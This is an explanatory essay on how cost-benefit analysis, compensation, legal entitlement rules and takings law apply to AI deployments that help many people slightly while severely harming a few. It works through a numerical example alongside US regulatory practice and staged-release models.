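# Concentrated harms and diffuse benefits in AI deployment: cost-benefit analysis, rights, compensation and redress

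## Who gains and who is hurt when an AI system is deployed

Most AI systems that companies and governments deploy help many people a little. A chatbot saves someone an hour on a letter, or a fraud-detection program saves each taxpayer a few dollars. Some of these systems also hurt a few people badly, such as a household next to the gas plant that powers the data centre, a user in a mental health crisis who gets a dangerous answer, or a family that a benefits office wrongly accuses of fraud.

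A *concentrated harm* is a severe loss that falls on a small number of people or on one group. A *diffuse benefit* is a gain spread over so many people that each receives little. When a deployment combines the two, someone has to decide whether it may go ahead and what, if anything, the people who gain owe the people who lose. The problem is much older than AI, and economists and lawyers developed the main tools for thinking about it with grain tariffs, polluting factories and public parks in mind.

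### Whether anyone can name the losers beforehand

Lists of AI harms usually sort them by type. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a guide for American lawmakers, lists six types: misinformation, bias in automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. It leaves out pollution and the use of copyrighted books because it covers only harms from using AI, not from building it. When deciding what the people harmed are owed, it helps more to sort cases by how well anyone could have identified those people before the deployment.

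Sometimes the people an AI system will harm can be identified from the start. Residents of Southaven, Mississippi, are suing xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over power plant noise that they say lowers the value of their homes (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). A separate suit over the plant's air pollution survived a motion to dismiss in October 2026 (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). Authors whose books train a language model can also be identified, since whoever copies the books has the titles. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, settled with authors over pirated copies of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them by July 2026 (ABC News, 2026, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*). Some authors' losses may not have been severe,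 but the company could have drawn up the list of those affected beforehand.

In other cases a deployer knows which group will suffer and roughly how large it is, but not who belongs to it. Teenagers in crisis who confide in a chatbot are an example. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate covers users of all ages and counts those who may be at risk, not those the chatbot has harmed, and OpenAI warns that such rare conversations are hard to count. Some families blame the chatbot for a death, including the family of a 15-year-old boy, as KQED reported in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Nobody can name the users at risk on the day of release, but the company can try to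 spot them later, during a conversation, though this will raise some false alarms. Families wrongly accused of benefit fraud are another example, because the agency has a file on every claimant but does not know which of them its program will wrongly flag.

Driverless cars will predictably harm some people, but nobody can identify the victims before a crash. An independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for the robotaxi company Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. Waymo says it has had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million miles, as Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, but the people who were spared injury cannot be identified and will never know they were spared.

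Philosophers and economists distinguish between an *identified victim*, a known person who suffers a harm or is going to, and a *statistical victim*, a person who will predictably suffer harm but whom no one can name in advance. Harms from using AI mostly have statistical victims. Harms from building it tend to have identified victims, because a company picks a site for its power plant and a set of books for its training data.

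### A worked example, and two tests for it

Suppose a company deploys an AI system, and ten million people gain $20 each while 500 people lose $300,000 each because of it.

| | People | Change for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gainers | 10,000,000 | +$20 | +$200 million |
| Losers | 500 | −$300,000 | −$150 million |
| Net | | | +$50 million |

The $20 is the most that a gainer could pay, once the system is running, and still be as well off as before. The $300,000 is the least that would make a loser as well off as before. Economists call this measure the *compensating variation*. It covers everything the loser cares about, including things with no market price, and it assumes that some sum of money would be enough. That assumption is reasonable for a damaged house but not for the death of a child, and some of the objections to this method start from its failure in such cases.

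A *Pareto improvement*, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that leaves at least one person better off and no one worse off. The deployment in the example fails this test because it leaves 500 people much worse off. It would fail even if only one person lost a dollar. The test is hard to dispute, but it is nearly useless for policy because almost every real decision leaves someone worse off.

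Nineteenth-century utilitarians thought that happiness could be measured, much like weight, and added up across people. The entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law recounts that most economists later gave up on this idea because nobody had found a way to measure different people's happiness on the same scale. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a substitute that compares only amounts of money. Under the *Kaldor–Hicks test*, a change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so.

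Kaldor's example was the 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, Britain's restrictions on imported grain. Repeal hurt landowners and helped everyone who bought bread. For Kaldor, it was enough that the bread buyers could have fully compensated the landowners and still been better off. He wrote that whether the landowners should actually receive compensation was "a political question", which an economist had no special authority to answer.

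The worked example passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. If each of the ten million gainers paid $15, that would raise $150 million, enough to fully compensate all 500 losers, and each gainer would keep $5. The deployment becomes a Pareto improvement if the gainers actually pay, but otherwise 500 people stay $300,000 poorer. The test doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because the net gain is $50 million in both. Much of the disagreement about concentrated harm is about whether this is a defect in the test.

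The margin in the example is fairly thin. The net gain disappears if each loser loses $400,000, or if there are 667 losers instead of 500. If lawyers, paperwork and proving claims cost more than $50 million on top of the $150 million in full compensation, gainers who had to pay for all of it would be better off without the system.

The test also has a technical flaw. Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass. This may happen when a change leaves society with more of one good and less of another. Those who gain from the change could compensate those who lose, but once it is made, those who would gain from reversing it could compensate everyone else. Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes and its reversal fails. The contradiction cannot arise if relative prices stay the same, as ordinary cost-benefit studies assume. That assumption seems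 safe for one chatbot or one data centre, but it would be much less safe for AI as a whole if AI made most office work cheap while land and electricity became more expensive. The worked example takes prices as fixed.

It also doesn't specify who the 500 are. Suppose they are chosen at random from the ten million users. Each user then has a certain gain of $20 and a 1-in-20,000 risk of losing $300,000, an average loss of $15. A user who cared only about averages would accept that risk. Suppose instead that the 500 live beside the power plant and never use the product. The total gains and losses are the same, but these 500 people bear all the losses and get none of the gains.

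### Property, liability and inalienability rules

Economists' tests help judge whether a change is worth making, but lawyers also have to settle who may stop it, and at what price. The standard vocabulary comes from *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972). When two people's interests conflict, as when one wants to run a factory and the other wants clean air, the state has to decide which of them gets what the paper calls the entitlement. Otherwise the stronger party simply wins. The state then has to choose how to protect that entitlement, and Calabresi and Melamed describe three ways.

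Under a *property rule*, no one may take the protected thing without its holder's consent, so the holder can set the price or refuse to sell. A singer's voice is one example involving AI. Tennessee's ELVIS Act extended artists' publicity rights to AI-generated voices, as Curl and Rozenshtein note. To the extent that a court will order an imitation off the market, a company that wants to sell songs in the singer's voice needs the singer's permission.

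Under a *liability rule*, others may take or damage the thing if they pay a price set by a court or legislature. The Anthropic settlement worked much like this. The company copied the books first and later paid about $3,000 a book, in a deal that a judge approved. No individual author set the price, so an author who would have accepted $500 gets the same amount as one who would have held out for $30,000. The law must also decide who holds an entitlement before it can choose a rule to protect it. The $1.5 billion settled claims over pirated copies. An earlier ruling had found that training a chatbot on copyrighted books was not in itself illegal, ABC News reported, so the company was entitled to train on the books and the authors had no right to charge for it.

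Under an *inalienability rule*, the holder of a right may not give it up, even by consent. For example, a law could bar chatbot users from signing away the right to sue for injury, so that any such waiver in the terms of service would be void. Calabresi and Melamed discuss bans of this sort on waivers in product sales. They point out that such a ban makes injured customers richer and uninjured customers slightly poorer, because the product costs more. They also treat limits on what minors may agree to as a form of paternalism, which rests on the belief that others sometimes judge a person's interests better than that person does. A ban on waivers by teenagers would rest on the same belief.

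All three rules can apply to the same thing at once. A property rule protects a house next to a planned data centre if the company wants to buy it, and a liability rule protects it if the government takes it for a power line. A rule of inalienability applies if the owner is drunk, because the owner then cannot validly sell it.

One reason to let a court set the price, rather than leave it to the people concerned as a property rule does, is that some of them may hold out for more. Calabresi and Melamed illustrate this with an imaginary tract of land called Guidacres. It has 1,000 owners, each of whom values a parcel at $8,000, and 100,000 townspeople would each pay $100 to turn it into a park. The park would cost the owners $8 million and bring the town $10 million. Yet it may never be created, because each owner has a reason to hold out for a share of the $2 million surplus, and the deal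 fails if enough of them ask for more than $10,000. Similarly, if all 500 losers in the worked example had a veto, the gainers could offer them at most $400,000 each on average, and a few stubborn neighbours could block a deal that would have left everyone better off. Townspeople also have a reason to understate what the park is worth to them and let others pay. That matters less here, since a company can collect from its users through the price of the product.

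A property rule is harder to apply to accidents than to parks. To give people a veto over accidental injury, a legislature would have to make every driver reach an agreement beforehand with everyone the driver might hit. That would be ruinously expensive, and it is impossible with statistical victims, because nobody can identify them in advance. A company can ask a power plant's neighbours for consent, but not the pedestrian whom one of its cars will hit next March. For that pedestrian, the realistic options are compensation afterwards, a ban or safety standard beforehand, or no protection at all.

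Calabresi and Melamed concede that liability rules can undercompensate people, because a court cannot tell what a thing is worth to its owner. Someone who says that a $10,000 plot is worth $12,000 to them may be bluffing, or may value it more because they grew up there. Courts and agencies therefore set compensation at an "objective" value, knowing that it will sometimes be too low. In the worked example, a family that loses $300,000 by its own honest reckoning may receive $200,000 for the house and nothing for having to leave. The family receives compensation but is still worse off, so the deployment is not a Pareto improvement.

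### Four views of when a deployment is acceptable

People who accept every number in the worked example can still disagree about whether the company should go ahead. On the net-benefit view it should, because everyone's gains and losses count equally, and turning down a deployment whose gains exceed its losses means choosing the larger loss. Defenders of compensation reply that a deployment is acceptable when those who gain actually compensate those it hurts for their losses, since a few people should not have to bear losses so that everyone else can benefit. On the rights view, no one may do certain things to a person for the sake of others' gains, however large the total gains or the later payment, and a deployment is acceptable only if it does none of these things. On the participation view, the people who stand to be hurt must have a real say, before the decision, in whether the deployment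 goes ahead and on what terms, because others are putting their lives at risk.

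## The view that total gains should exceed total losses

People who hold the net-benefit view can still care what happens to the 500 losers in the worked example. They argue that a government does best for everyone over time if it judges each project by its total gains minus its total losses, and that it has better ways to help losers than blocking projects that do more good than harm.

### Why go by the total

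Most people who lose from one decision gain from many others. If a government always picks the option with the largest net gain, the losses should roughly even out and nearly everyone should end up ahead. *Efficiency and Equity in Regulation* (Cecot, 2023) lists this expectation among the standard reasons for letting regulators ignore who gains and who loses.

The argument works well for small losses but less well for severe ones. Someone who loses $300,000 would have to gain $20 from each of 15,000 other deployments to make it up. Suppose a country approves 100 deployments like the one in the example, each with 500 losers drawn at random from the ten million users. Nearly everyone ends up $2,000 ahead, but about one person in 200 has lost $300,000. Those people could still have accepted the policy at the start, because everyone faced the same odds and the average person gains $500. That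 defence fails if the odds differ, for example if the same few neighbourhoods get all the power plants.

If a new system prevents more injuries than it causes, then each month a regulator delays it to make it safer, people suffer injuries that it would have prevented. If Waymo's count of avoided injury crashes is right, a slower rollout would have left more people hurt. Nobody can identify the people hurt by a delay, so they don't sue or speak at hearings, whereas people injured by a system sometimes do. Adding up all the gains and losses is a way to count both groups.

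The argument that has most influenced economists comes from Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued in 1994 that lawmakers should design legal rules for efficiency and leave redistribution to the income tax. Redistributive taxes reduce the incentive to earn, because people keep less of each extra dollar. Economists call the resulting waste *deadweight loss*. A legal rule that shifts money from rich to poor has the same effect, since it also makes a higher income worth less, but it causes a further loss by distorting whatever behaviour it regulates.

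Suppose courts made rich drivers pay double damages to poor victims. Rich people would gain less from earning more, just as under a tax, and they would also spend more on avoiding accidents than the accidents cost. The government could instead keep ordinary damages, raise taxes on the rich by the same amount and give the money to the poor. Work incentives would be no worse than under double damages, the rich would no longer overspend on precautions, and in principle everyone could be better off.

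### Whether taxes can repay the losers

The first half of this argument holds for many kinds of rules. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, points out that a rule can discourage work without mentioning income. If it raises the price of electricity or new cars, people can buy less with any extra money they earn.

Hemel also describes an exception that matters for concentrated harm. A rule requiring airlines to provide more legroom would favour the better-off, because tall people would gain from it and they earn more on average. But it wouldn't change anyone's reason to work, because earning more doesn't make an adult taller. Similarly, a rule that compensates pedestrians hit by driverless cars need not discourage anyone from earning more, because the payment is for having been hit.

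Income tax rates also can't single out the 500 losers, because the rates depend on income and the losers have nothing in common on their tax returns. If two families earn the same and only one lives beside the power plant, no change in tax rates can give $300,000 to that family and nothing to the other. Kaplow and Shavell give a good reason to leave the general gap between rich and poor to the tax system, but they don't show that it can repay 500 particular households.

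Even where taxes could compensate the people who lose, governments seldom make the transfers. Cecot cites the legal scholars Richard Revesz, who describes how poorly the tax system compensates people for the side effects of environmental, health and safety rules, and Zachary Liscow, who argues that the standard division of labour fails in practice. An agency that approves a harmful project usually has no power to change anyone's taxes. Congress has that power, but the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require it to compensate anyone.

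Cecot still defends cost-benefit analysis. She argues that the realistic alternative is politics dominated by wealthy and well-organised groups, and that disadvantaged groups do better when an agency has to publish its calculations. She proposes that agencies use the grants and subsidies they already control to help people who lose from a rule. That would answer part of the objection, but it abandons the idea that regulators can leave helping those people to someone else.

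### How a US agency adds up gains and losses

President Reagan first required American agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules in 1981. President Clinton replaced his order in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which covers, among others, rules with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, reviews the analyses and sets out the method in Circular A-4. The order applies to government rules, such as a safety standard for driverless cars. A company doesn't have to do such an analysis before it releases a chatbot, but the worked example can still show how the method works.

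The analyst starts with a *baseline*, a forecast of what would happen without the decision. If 100 of the 500 losers would have lost just as much under the system that the AI replaces, the deployment causes $120 million in losses rather than $150 million, and the net gain is $80 million. Disputes about AI often depend on the baseline, because a system that makes serious mistakes may replace people who made more of them.

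The net-benefit view also requires comparing alternatives, because the aim is the largest net gain and not merely a positive one. Suppose that $30 million of safeguards would cut the number of losers from 500 to 200. Losses would fall to $60 million and the net gain would rise to $110 million, so the net-benefit view favours the safer version. An analyst who compared only launching with not launching would have approved the version without the safeguards.

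The analyst then converts the effects, including deaths, into dollars. To value deaths, agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If a million people would each pay $10 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value is $10 million. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses $7.4 million in 2006 dollars. *Distributional Weights in Economic Analysis* (Hahn and Muller, 2023) updates this to $10.53 million for 2021.

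Hemel, in *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*, gives the example of a car safety standard that costs $9 per vehicle and saves one life for every million vehicles sold. If a life is valued at $10 million, the benefit is $10 per vehicle, so the standard passes a cost-benefit test. Agencies use the same value per life for rich and poor people.

Analysts who use this method don't have to ask what sum would compensate a parent for a child's death, because they price only small risks to people nobody can yet identify. The method also leads to results many people will not accept. At $10 million a life, for example, ten million gains of $20 each outweigh 19 deaths.

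The analyst then *discounts* each gain or loss so that it counts for less the later it comes, dividing an amount that arrives in *t* years by (1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the annual discount rate. In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, OMB asks for results at both 3% and 7%. Its 2023 revision set a default of 2%, as Xie notes in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Suppose that pollution from the power plant costs each neighbour $300,000 in illness 30 years from now. Each loss counts as about $166,000 at 2% but only $39,000 at 7%. Users get their $20 straight away, so a high rate makes the deployment look much better.

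The analyst considers *distribution*, meaning who gains and who loses, only at the end. Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to consider it, but they usually do so in a separate part of the analysis, if at all. Equitable Growth (2023), an American research group, gives the example of a 2019 Trump administration proposal to restrict who could receive food aid. The official analysis listed billions of dollars in lost benefits only as a "transfer" from the recipients to the federal government. A transfer doesn't change the total, because one side gains what the other loses, so the food money that families lost didn't affect the main result.

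### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

A *distributional weight* is a multiplier that makes a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person count for more. In the Circular A-4 of November 2023, OMB for the first time gave agencies the option of using such weights, with this formula:

weight = (income ÷ median income)^−1.4

The exponent describes how fast the benefit of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. A 1% rise in someone's income reduces that benefit by about 1.4%. The Economic Policy Institute, which supported the change, argued that weights correct a plain error in ordinary analyses, which treat a dollar as worth the same to everyone.

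The weights can reverse the result of the worked example. The table below assumes that the ten million users have the median income, so their $200 million in gains keeps a weight of 1.

| Losers' income | Weight | Weighted loss | Weighted net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the median | 0.38 | $57 million | +$143 million |
| The median | 1 | $150 million | +$50 million |
| Half the median | 2.64 | $396 million | −$196 million |
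| A quarter of the median | 6.96 | $1,045 million | −$845 million |

If the losers live on half the median income, the $50 million net gain becomes a loss of about $196 million. The deployment breaks even when the losers' income is about 81% of the median, so they don't have to be very poor for it to fail. If the users earn one and a half times the median, their gains shrink to $113 million and the deployment fails even when the losers are on the median income.

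These weights correct for poverty but not for concentration, because they depend only on a person's income. If all 500 losers have the median income, the weighted result is the same as the unweighted one, although each of them loses $300,000. The reasoning behind the formula also supports a correction for the size of the loss, because if each dollar matters more to people who have less, the last dollars of a very large loss hurt more than the first. On the same assumptions, when a median household loses half of everything it will ever be able to spend, each lost dollar counts as about $1.60 on average. If each $300,000 loss were that large, the total loss would count as $240 million and the deployment would fail the test.

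Agencies had little time to try the weights. OMB rescinded the 2023 circular on February 12, 2025, according to a White House list of its memoranda, and brought back the version from 2003. In April, OMB's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) did the same for its guidance on federal spending programmes, returning to a text from 1992. The 2003 Circular A-4 still encourages agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but it has no weights, as Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026) note in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*

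### Objections to weights

Under this formula, a person's weight grows without limit as their income approaches zero, so a handful of extremely poor people can determine the result for everyone. Hahn and Muller call this the *dictator paradox*. In the worked example, one losing household with a reported income of 1% of the median would have a weight of 631. Its $300,000 loss would count as $189 million, nearly enough to cancel the gains of ten million users.

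Hahn and Muller show that this can happen with real data. They examined an EPA proposal to tighten the limit on fine particles in the air from 12 to 10 micrograms per cubic metre, using incomes for about 242,000 households. When they weighted each household separately, 66% of the net benefits went to the poorest 0.01%, or roughly 24 households in a sample of that size. Sorting the same households into four income groups instead reduced the weighted benefits from $750 million to $587 million.

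An agency can limit the problem with a cap. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), for example, tells its analysts to treat everyone in the poorest 5% as if they earned the 5th-percentile household income. Hahn and Muller worry about how this values the welfare of the very poorest. Still, a cap prevents a few misreported incomes from determining a decision, and the worked example fails at half the median income with or without a cap. The paradox is a good argument against applying the formula household by household, but it gives little reason to reject moderate weights for broad groups.

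Hemel raises a different difficulty with rules that save lives. In the car example, suppose a poorer buyer would pay only $6 for the extra safety because they need the money more urgently for other things. The standard costs the buyer $9, so they lose $3 by their own reckoning. An agency that uses the same value of life for everyone instead records a gain of $1. If it then multiplies that gain by 2.64 because the buyer is poor, the error grows. Using a lower value of life for poorer people would correct the error, but many would find that offensive, and it could mean weaker safety standards for the cars poorer people buy. Hemel concludes that agencies do better to weight everyone's gains and losses equally and use the same value of life for everyone.

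That conclusion depends on who pays. Hahn and Muller find that using the average value of life can benefit a poorer group if the group bears only a small share of the cost. A power plant's neighbours would usually pay very little for a cleaner plant because the company and its customers would pay most of the cost, so valuing the neighbours' lives at the national average works in their favour.

Hemel also argues that the 2023 circular counted the benefit of moving money to poorer people but left out the harm to work incentives. He warns that a court could strike down a rule on that ground, because American law requires agencies to consider every important aspect of a problem. He is right about the omission, but agencies could fix it by estimating the lost tax revenue with methods that tax economists already use. The omission also matters less for accidents and pollution than for benefits tied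 to income, for the reason given in the airline example.

### How often agencies work out who loses

Cecot and colleagues looked at 907 analyses of proposed policies from 2016 to 2020 and found that agencies rarely know who gains and who loses. People in the dispute over weights assume that agencies have this information.

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 200 | 489 | 218 |
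| Discussed effects on a group of people | 17 | 28 | 15 |
| Calculated a group's net gain or loss | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Used distributional weights | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two American analyses that calculated a group's net result covered a rule on methane from oil and gas wells on tribal lands and the rule's later withdrawal. The European one covered limits on workers' exposure to cancer-causing substances.

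The count of American analyses that discussed effects on a group is probably too low, because Cecot and colleagues searched only analyses that put a dollar value on at least some costs and some benefits. Of the 45 they could find, 17 (38%) discussed effects on a group, compared with 9% of the full 200. For Britain and the EU they relied mainly on a keyword search, which may have missed a few. They also accept that some policies have no distributional effects worth measuring. The main finding is largely unaffected, because even analysts who discussed a group almost never worked out whether it would gain or lose overall.

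British experience gives little support for using weights. The Treasury's guidance has encouraged them since 2003, with an exponent of 1.3, and OMB cited that experience when it proposed its own. Yet only five of the 489 British analyses used them, all from one department. Two concerned help with energy bills, two the minimum wage and one home energy efficiency. In one analysis of energy subsidies, officials gave the poorest tenth of households a weight of 5.3 and the richest tenth 0.3, but Cecot and colleagues found no breakdown of who would pay. In the minimum wage analyses, officials weighted the workers' gains but not the employers' costs, and weighting only one side can make almost any transfer look worthwhile.

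An earlier US count, in Cecot's *Incorporating Equity Concerns in Regulation*, covers 187 analyses over a longer period, from October 2003 to January 2021. Only two gave the net benefits for a demographic group. (The samples overlap, so these may be the same two.) About 20% calculated some benefits by group and 19% some costs by group, but the benefits were usually for groups of people and the costs for groups of businesses, so a reader could seldom subtract one from the other. These figures varied much less between presidents than between agencies. Cecot and colleagues later checked the first two years of the Biden administration, which had made equity a priority, and found no analysis that calculated a group's net benefits.

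This weakens the case for leaving it to someone else to help the losers. If the agency that makes a decision doesn't work out who loses, Congress is unlikely to know whom to help.

### When federal agencies use AI themselves

Federal agencies follow a separate procedure when they deploy AI in their own work. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets extra requirements for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. OMB presumes that this includes systems that detect fraud in government services, which could wrongly accuse a family.

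Before an agency deploys such a system, it has to test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards it must monitor the system, keep suitable human oversight and, where appropriate, give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. The impact assessment includes some parts of a cost-benefit analysis. In it, the agency states the expected benefit, compares the system with its existing process, lists direct costs and expected savings, and describes possible effects on privacy and civil rights. But OMB doesn't ask the agency to estimate how much wrongly treated people will lose, or to compare their losses with the savings. An official who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and another official signs to accept the risk, which is borne by people outside the agency.

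An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements if meeting it would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or if it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The first ground applies net-benefit reasoning to the safeguard itself. The second ground lets the officer put the agency's work ahead of a safeguard without estimating the harm to anyone. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year. The Biden administration had a similar waiver process, and the 2025 memorandum adds an explicit duty to disclose waivers publicly, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*.

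Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *OMB's AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies* reports that some of the 28 agencies it contacted had met the requirements and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. It also found that others had reclassified systems. The Department of Energy, for example, relabeled two systems as not high-impact, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant at a national laboratory, which exempted them. That may well be correct for an office assistant, but whether the requirements apply depends heavily on each agency's judgment of its own systems. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a register of what agencies have published, lists 3,611 AI systems, of which 445 are high-impact and 16 have an appeal process. Many agencies left the question about appeals blank, so the true number may be higher.

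### Testing on a small group first

All these methods require someone to estimate harms in advance, and for a new AI system the estimate may be little better than a guess. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, ask what a regulator who wants the largest net gain should do then. In their model, one developer could release an AI system to a whole population over two periods. The system benefits its users but may harm them, and it may harm everyone else too. Nobody knows how large the harms are, and the developer is more optimistic than the public.

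If the expected harm is small enough, the regulator should allow full release at once. Otherwise, the regulator should limit the first period to a test group, then approve the system for everyone or withdraw it, depending on the results. The best size for the test group is

test group = κ × (αΛN ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α)), up to a maximum of κ

Here *N* is the whole population and *κ* is the number of testers that would reveal the harm with certainty. The number *α*, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly the chance of learning how harmful the system is rises with the number of testers. *Λ* is the expected later gain per person from a better-informed decision, divided by the expected net harm now from each extra tester. With ten million people, *κ* = 100,000, *α* = 0.5 and *Λ* = 0.01, the regulator should test on 25,000 people, which gives a 50% chance of learning how harmful the system is. If *Λ*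 doubles, the best number of testers rises to 100,000.

An alternative is to let the developer release the system and make it pay for any harm. In the model, this works perfectly if the developer and the public agree about the risk, but an optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases the system too widely too soon. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this only if the regulator knew what the developer believed, and the developer would have a reason to misstate it. A limit on the number of users would not require the regulator to know this.

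The model also bears on what is lost by delaying a release. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans showing that faster release can be right when using a system reveals its harms and the release can be reversed. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, however, find reasons to wait when people learn about the risk over time whether or not anyone uses the system. Releasing to a test group is a compromise between releasing fully and waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues give the recent example of Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations before any wider release.

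A test large enough to detect a rare, severe harm will probably hurt some of the testers, who carry the risk so that everyone else can learn from it. In the version of the worked example where losses fall at random, each user has a 1-in-20,000 risk of losing $300,000. The company would need about 60,000 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such loss, and on average three of them would lose $300,000. With 10,000 testers, it would more likely than not see no harm and might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

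Guerreiro and colleagues assume that all households are identical and that the government can move money between them without waste, so it makes no difference in their model who joins the test. In their main version, testers know the average risk to themselves and pay less for the product because of it. In a second version, users overlook that risk and pay the full price, so they lose on average. A teenager in crisis who tries a new chatbot is probably more like the users in the second version.

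OMB's rules for federal agencies give little protection to people in this position. Pilot programmes of limited size and length are exempt from the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI, although agencies must still apply the safeguards "where practicable". Participants can opt out only "when possible". A family whose benefit claim goes through a pilot may therefore face the risk of a false accusation with less protection than families whose claims come later.

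## The view that those who gain must pay those who lose

On the compensation view, taxpayers and later claimants owe something to a family wrongly accused of fraud in a pilot programme, because they benefit from the better system that the pilot produces. By the same reasoning, the company in the worked example may go ahead only if the 500 losers actually receive their $150 million.

American courts apply a similar idea to property. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), a shipbuilder defaulted on a contract to build boats for the Navy, and the government took ten unfinished hulls and the materials for them, as the contract allowed. The shipbuilder's unpaid suppliers held liens on the hulls and materials, which entitled them to recover their money from that property. Nobody can enforce a lien against the government's property, so the liens became worthless. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled that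 the government had taken the liens and owed the suppliers whatever they had been worth.

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The Court said this rule is meant to stop the government from "forcing some people alone to bear public burdens" that the whole public ought to bear. The boats were for everyone's defence, but a few suppliers ended up paying for part of them. The Court also accepted that the government can damage property without taking it, and three dissenting justices thought the government had done only that here.

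### What counts as a taking

A *taking* is government seizure of private property, or regulation severe enough to count as seizure. The simplest case is physical seizure, such as a state taking a field for a road. Even a small physical occupation counts. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that New York had committed a taking by requiring a landlord to let a cable company attach equipment to an apartment building.

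A regulation that leaves land with no economic value is also a taking, under a 1992 decision about a man who bought two beachfront lots in South Carolina and was then barred from building on them. The government does not have to pay, however, if the regulation only forbids something that property or nuisance law already prohibited.

Most regulations reduce the value of property without destroying it. Courts judge these regulations by a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The company owned Grand Central Terminal and wanted to build an office tower above it, but the city had made the station a landmark and refused permission. Courts weigh how much the owner loses, how far the rule upsets the expectations on which the owner invested, and what kind of action the government took. A physical invasion is more likely to count as a taking than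 a general programme that adjusts what everyone may do with their land.

The Court found no taking. Penn Central could use the station as before and earn a reasonable return, and it could transfer its unused building rights to nearby sites. The Court accepted that the law hurt some owners much more than others, but held that an uneven burden did not by itself make the law a taking. It also thought Penn Central gained something from a law that protected hundreds of other buildings. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, asked whether all the city's taxpayers should bear the cost of preserving landmarks or whether the city could impose it on individual owners.

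The three factors have no fixed weights, so owners often can't predict whether they will win. Compensation also depends more on the kind of interference than on the size of the loss. An owner would probably get nothing if a zoning change cut the value of a $1 million property by $300,000, but the government would have to pay if it took a $500 strip of the land.

### Michelman's rule

Arranging compensation costs money, sometimes more than the compensation is worth. In *Property, Utility, and Fairness* (1967), the legal scholar Frank Michelman proposed a rule for deciding when to pay, based on comparing three amounts.

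The *efficiency gain*, $50 million in the worked example, is the total gain minus the total loss. *Settlement costs* are the time, effort and money it takes to agree on payments that would satisfy the losers. They include what it takes to handle other people's claims that officials can't easily tell apart from the losers', but not the payments themselves, which are only transfers.

*Demoralization costs* arise if nobody compensates the losers. They include the distress this causes the losers and their sympathisers, on top of the original loss. They also include whatever society loses when these people, and others who fear the same treatment, work or invest less. For example, if 10,000 homeowners near proposed data centres each put off an improvement that would have been worth $2,000 more than it cost, that adds $20 million to the demoralization costs.

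If settlement costs and demoralization costs are both larger than the efficiency gain, the government should drop the project. Otherwise it should go ahead and accept whichever cost is lower. It should therefore compensate the losers if settlement costs are lower than both demoralization costs and the efficiency gain. The table applies this rule to the worked example.

| Settlement costs | Demoralization costs | Michelman's rule | Net gain left |
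|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $40 million | Go ahead and pay | $30 million |
| $40 million | $20 million | Go ahead without paying | $30 million |
| $70 million | $20 million | Go ahead without paying | $30 million |
| $60 million | $70 million | Do not go ahead | None |

A strict defender of compensation would disagree with the second and third rows. In the second, they would still compensate the losers and accept a net gain of $10 million. In the third, they would stop the deployment, because the users could not cover both the payments and the settlement costs and still be better off. Michelman's rule lets that deployment go ahead and leaves the losers unpaid. The rule is a more careful version of the net-benefit view, since it recommends compensation only when paying costs less than not paying.

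Demoralization costs are also very hard to measure, and they may be lowest for people with the strongest claims. A family may not change its behaviour at all if it never learns why a benefits office flagged its file, or if it never expected fair treatment from the office, and under the rule that would be a reason not to pay.

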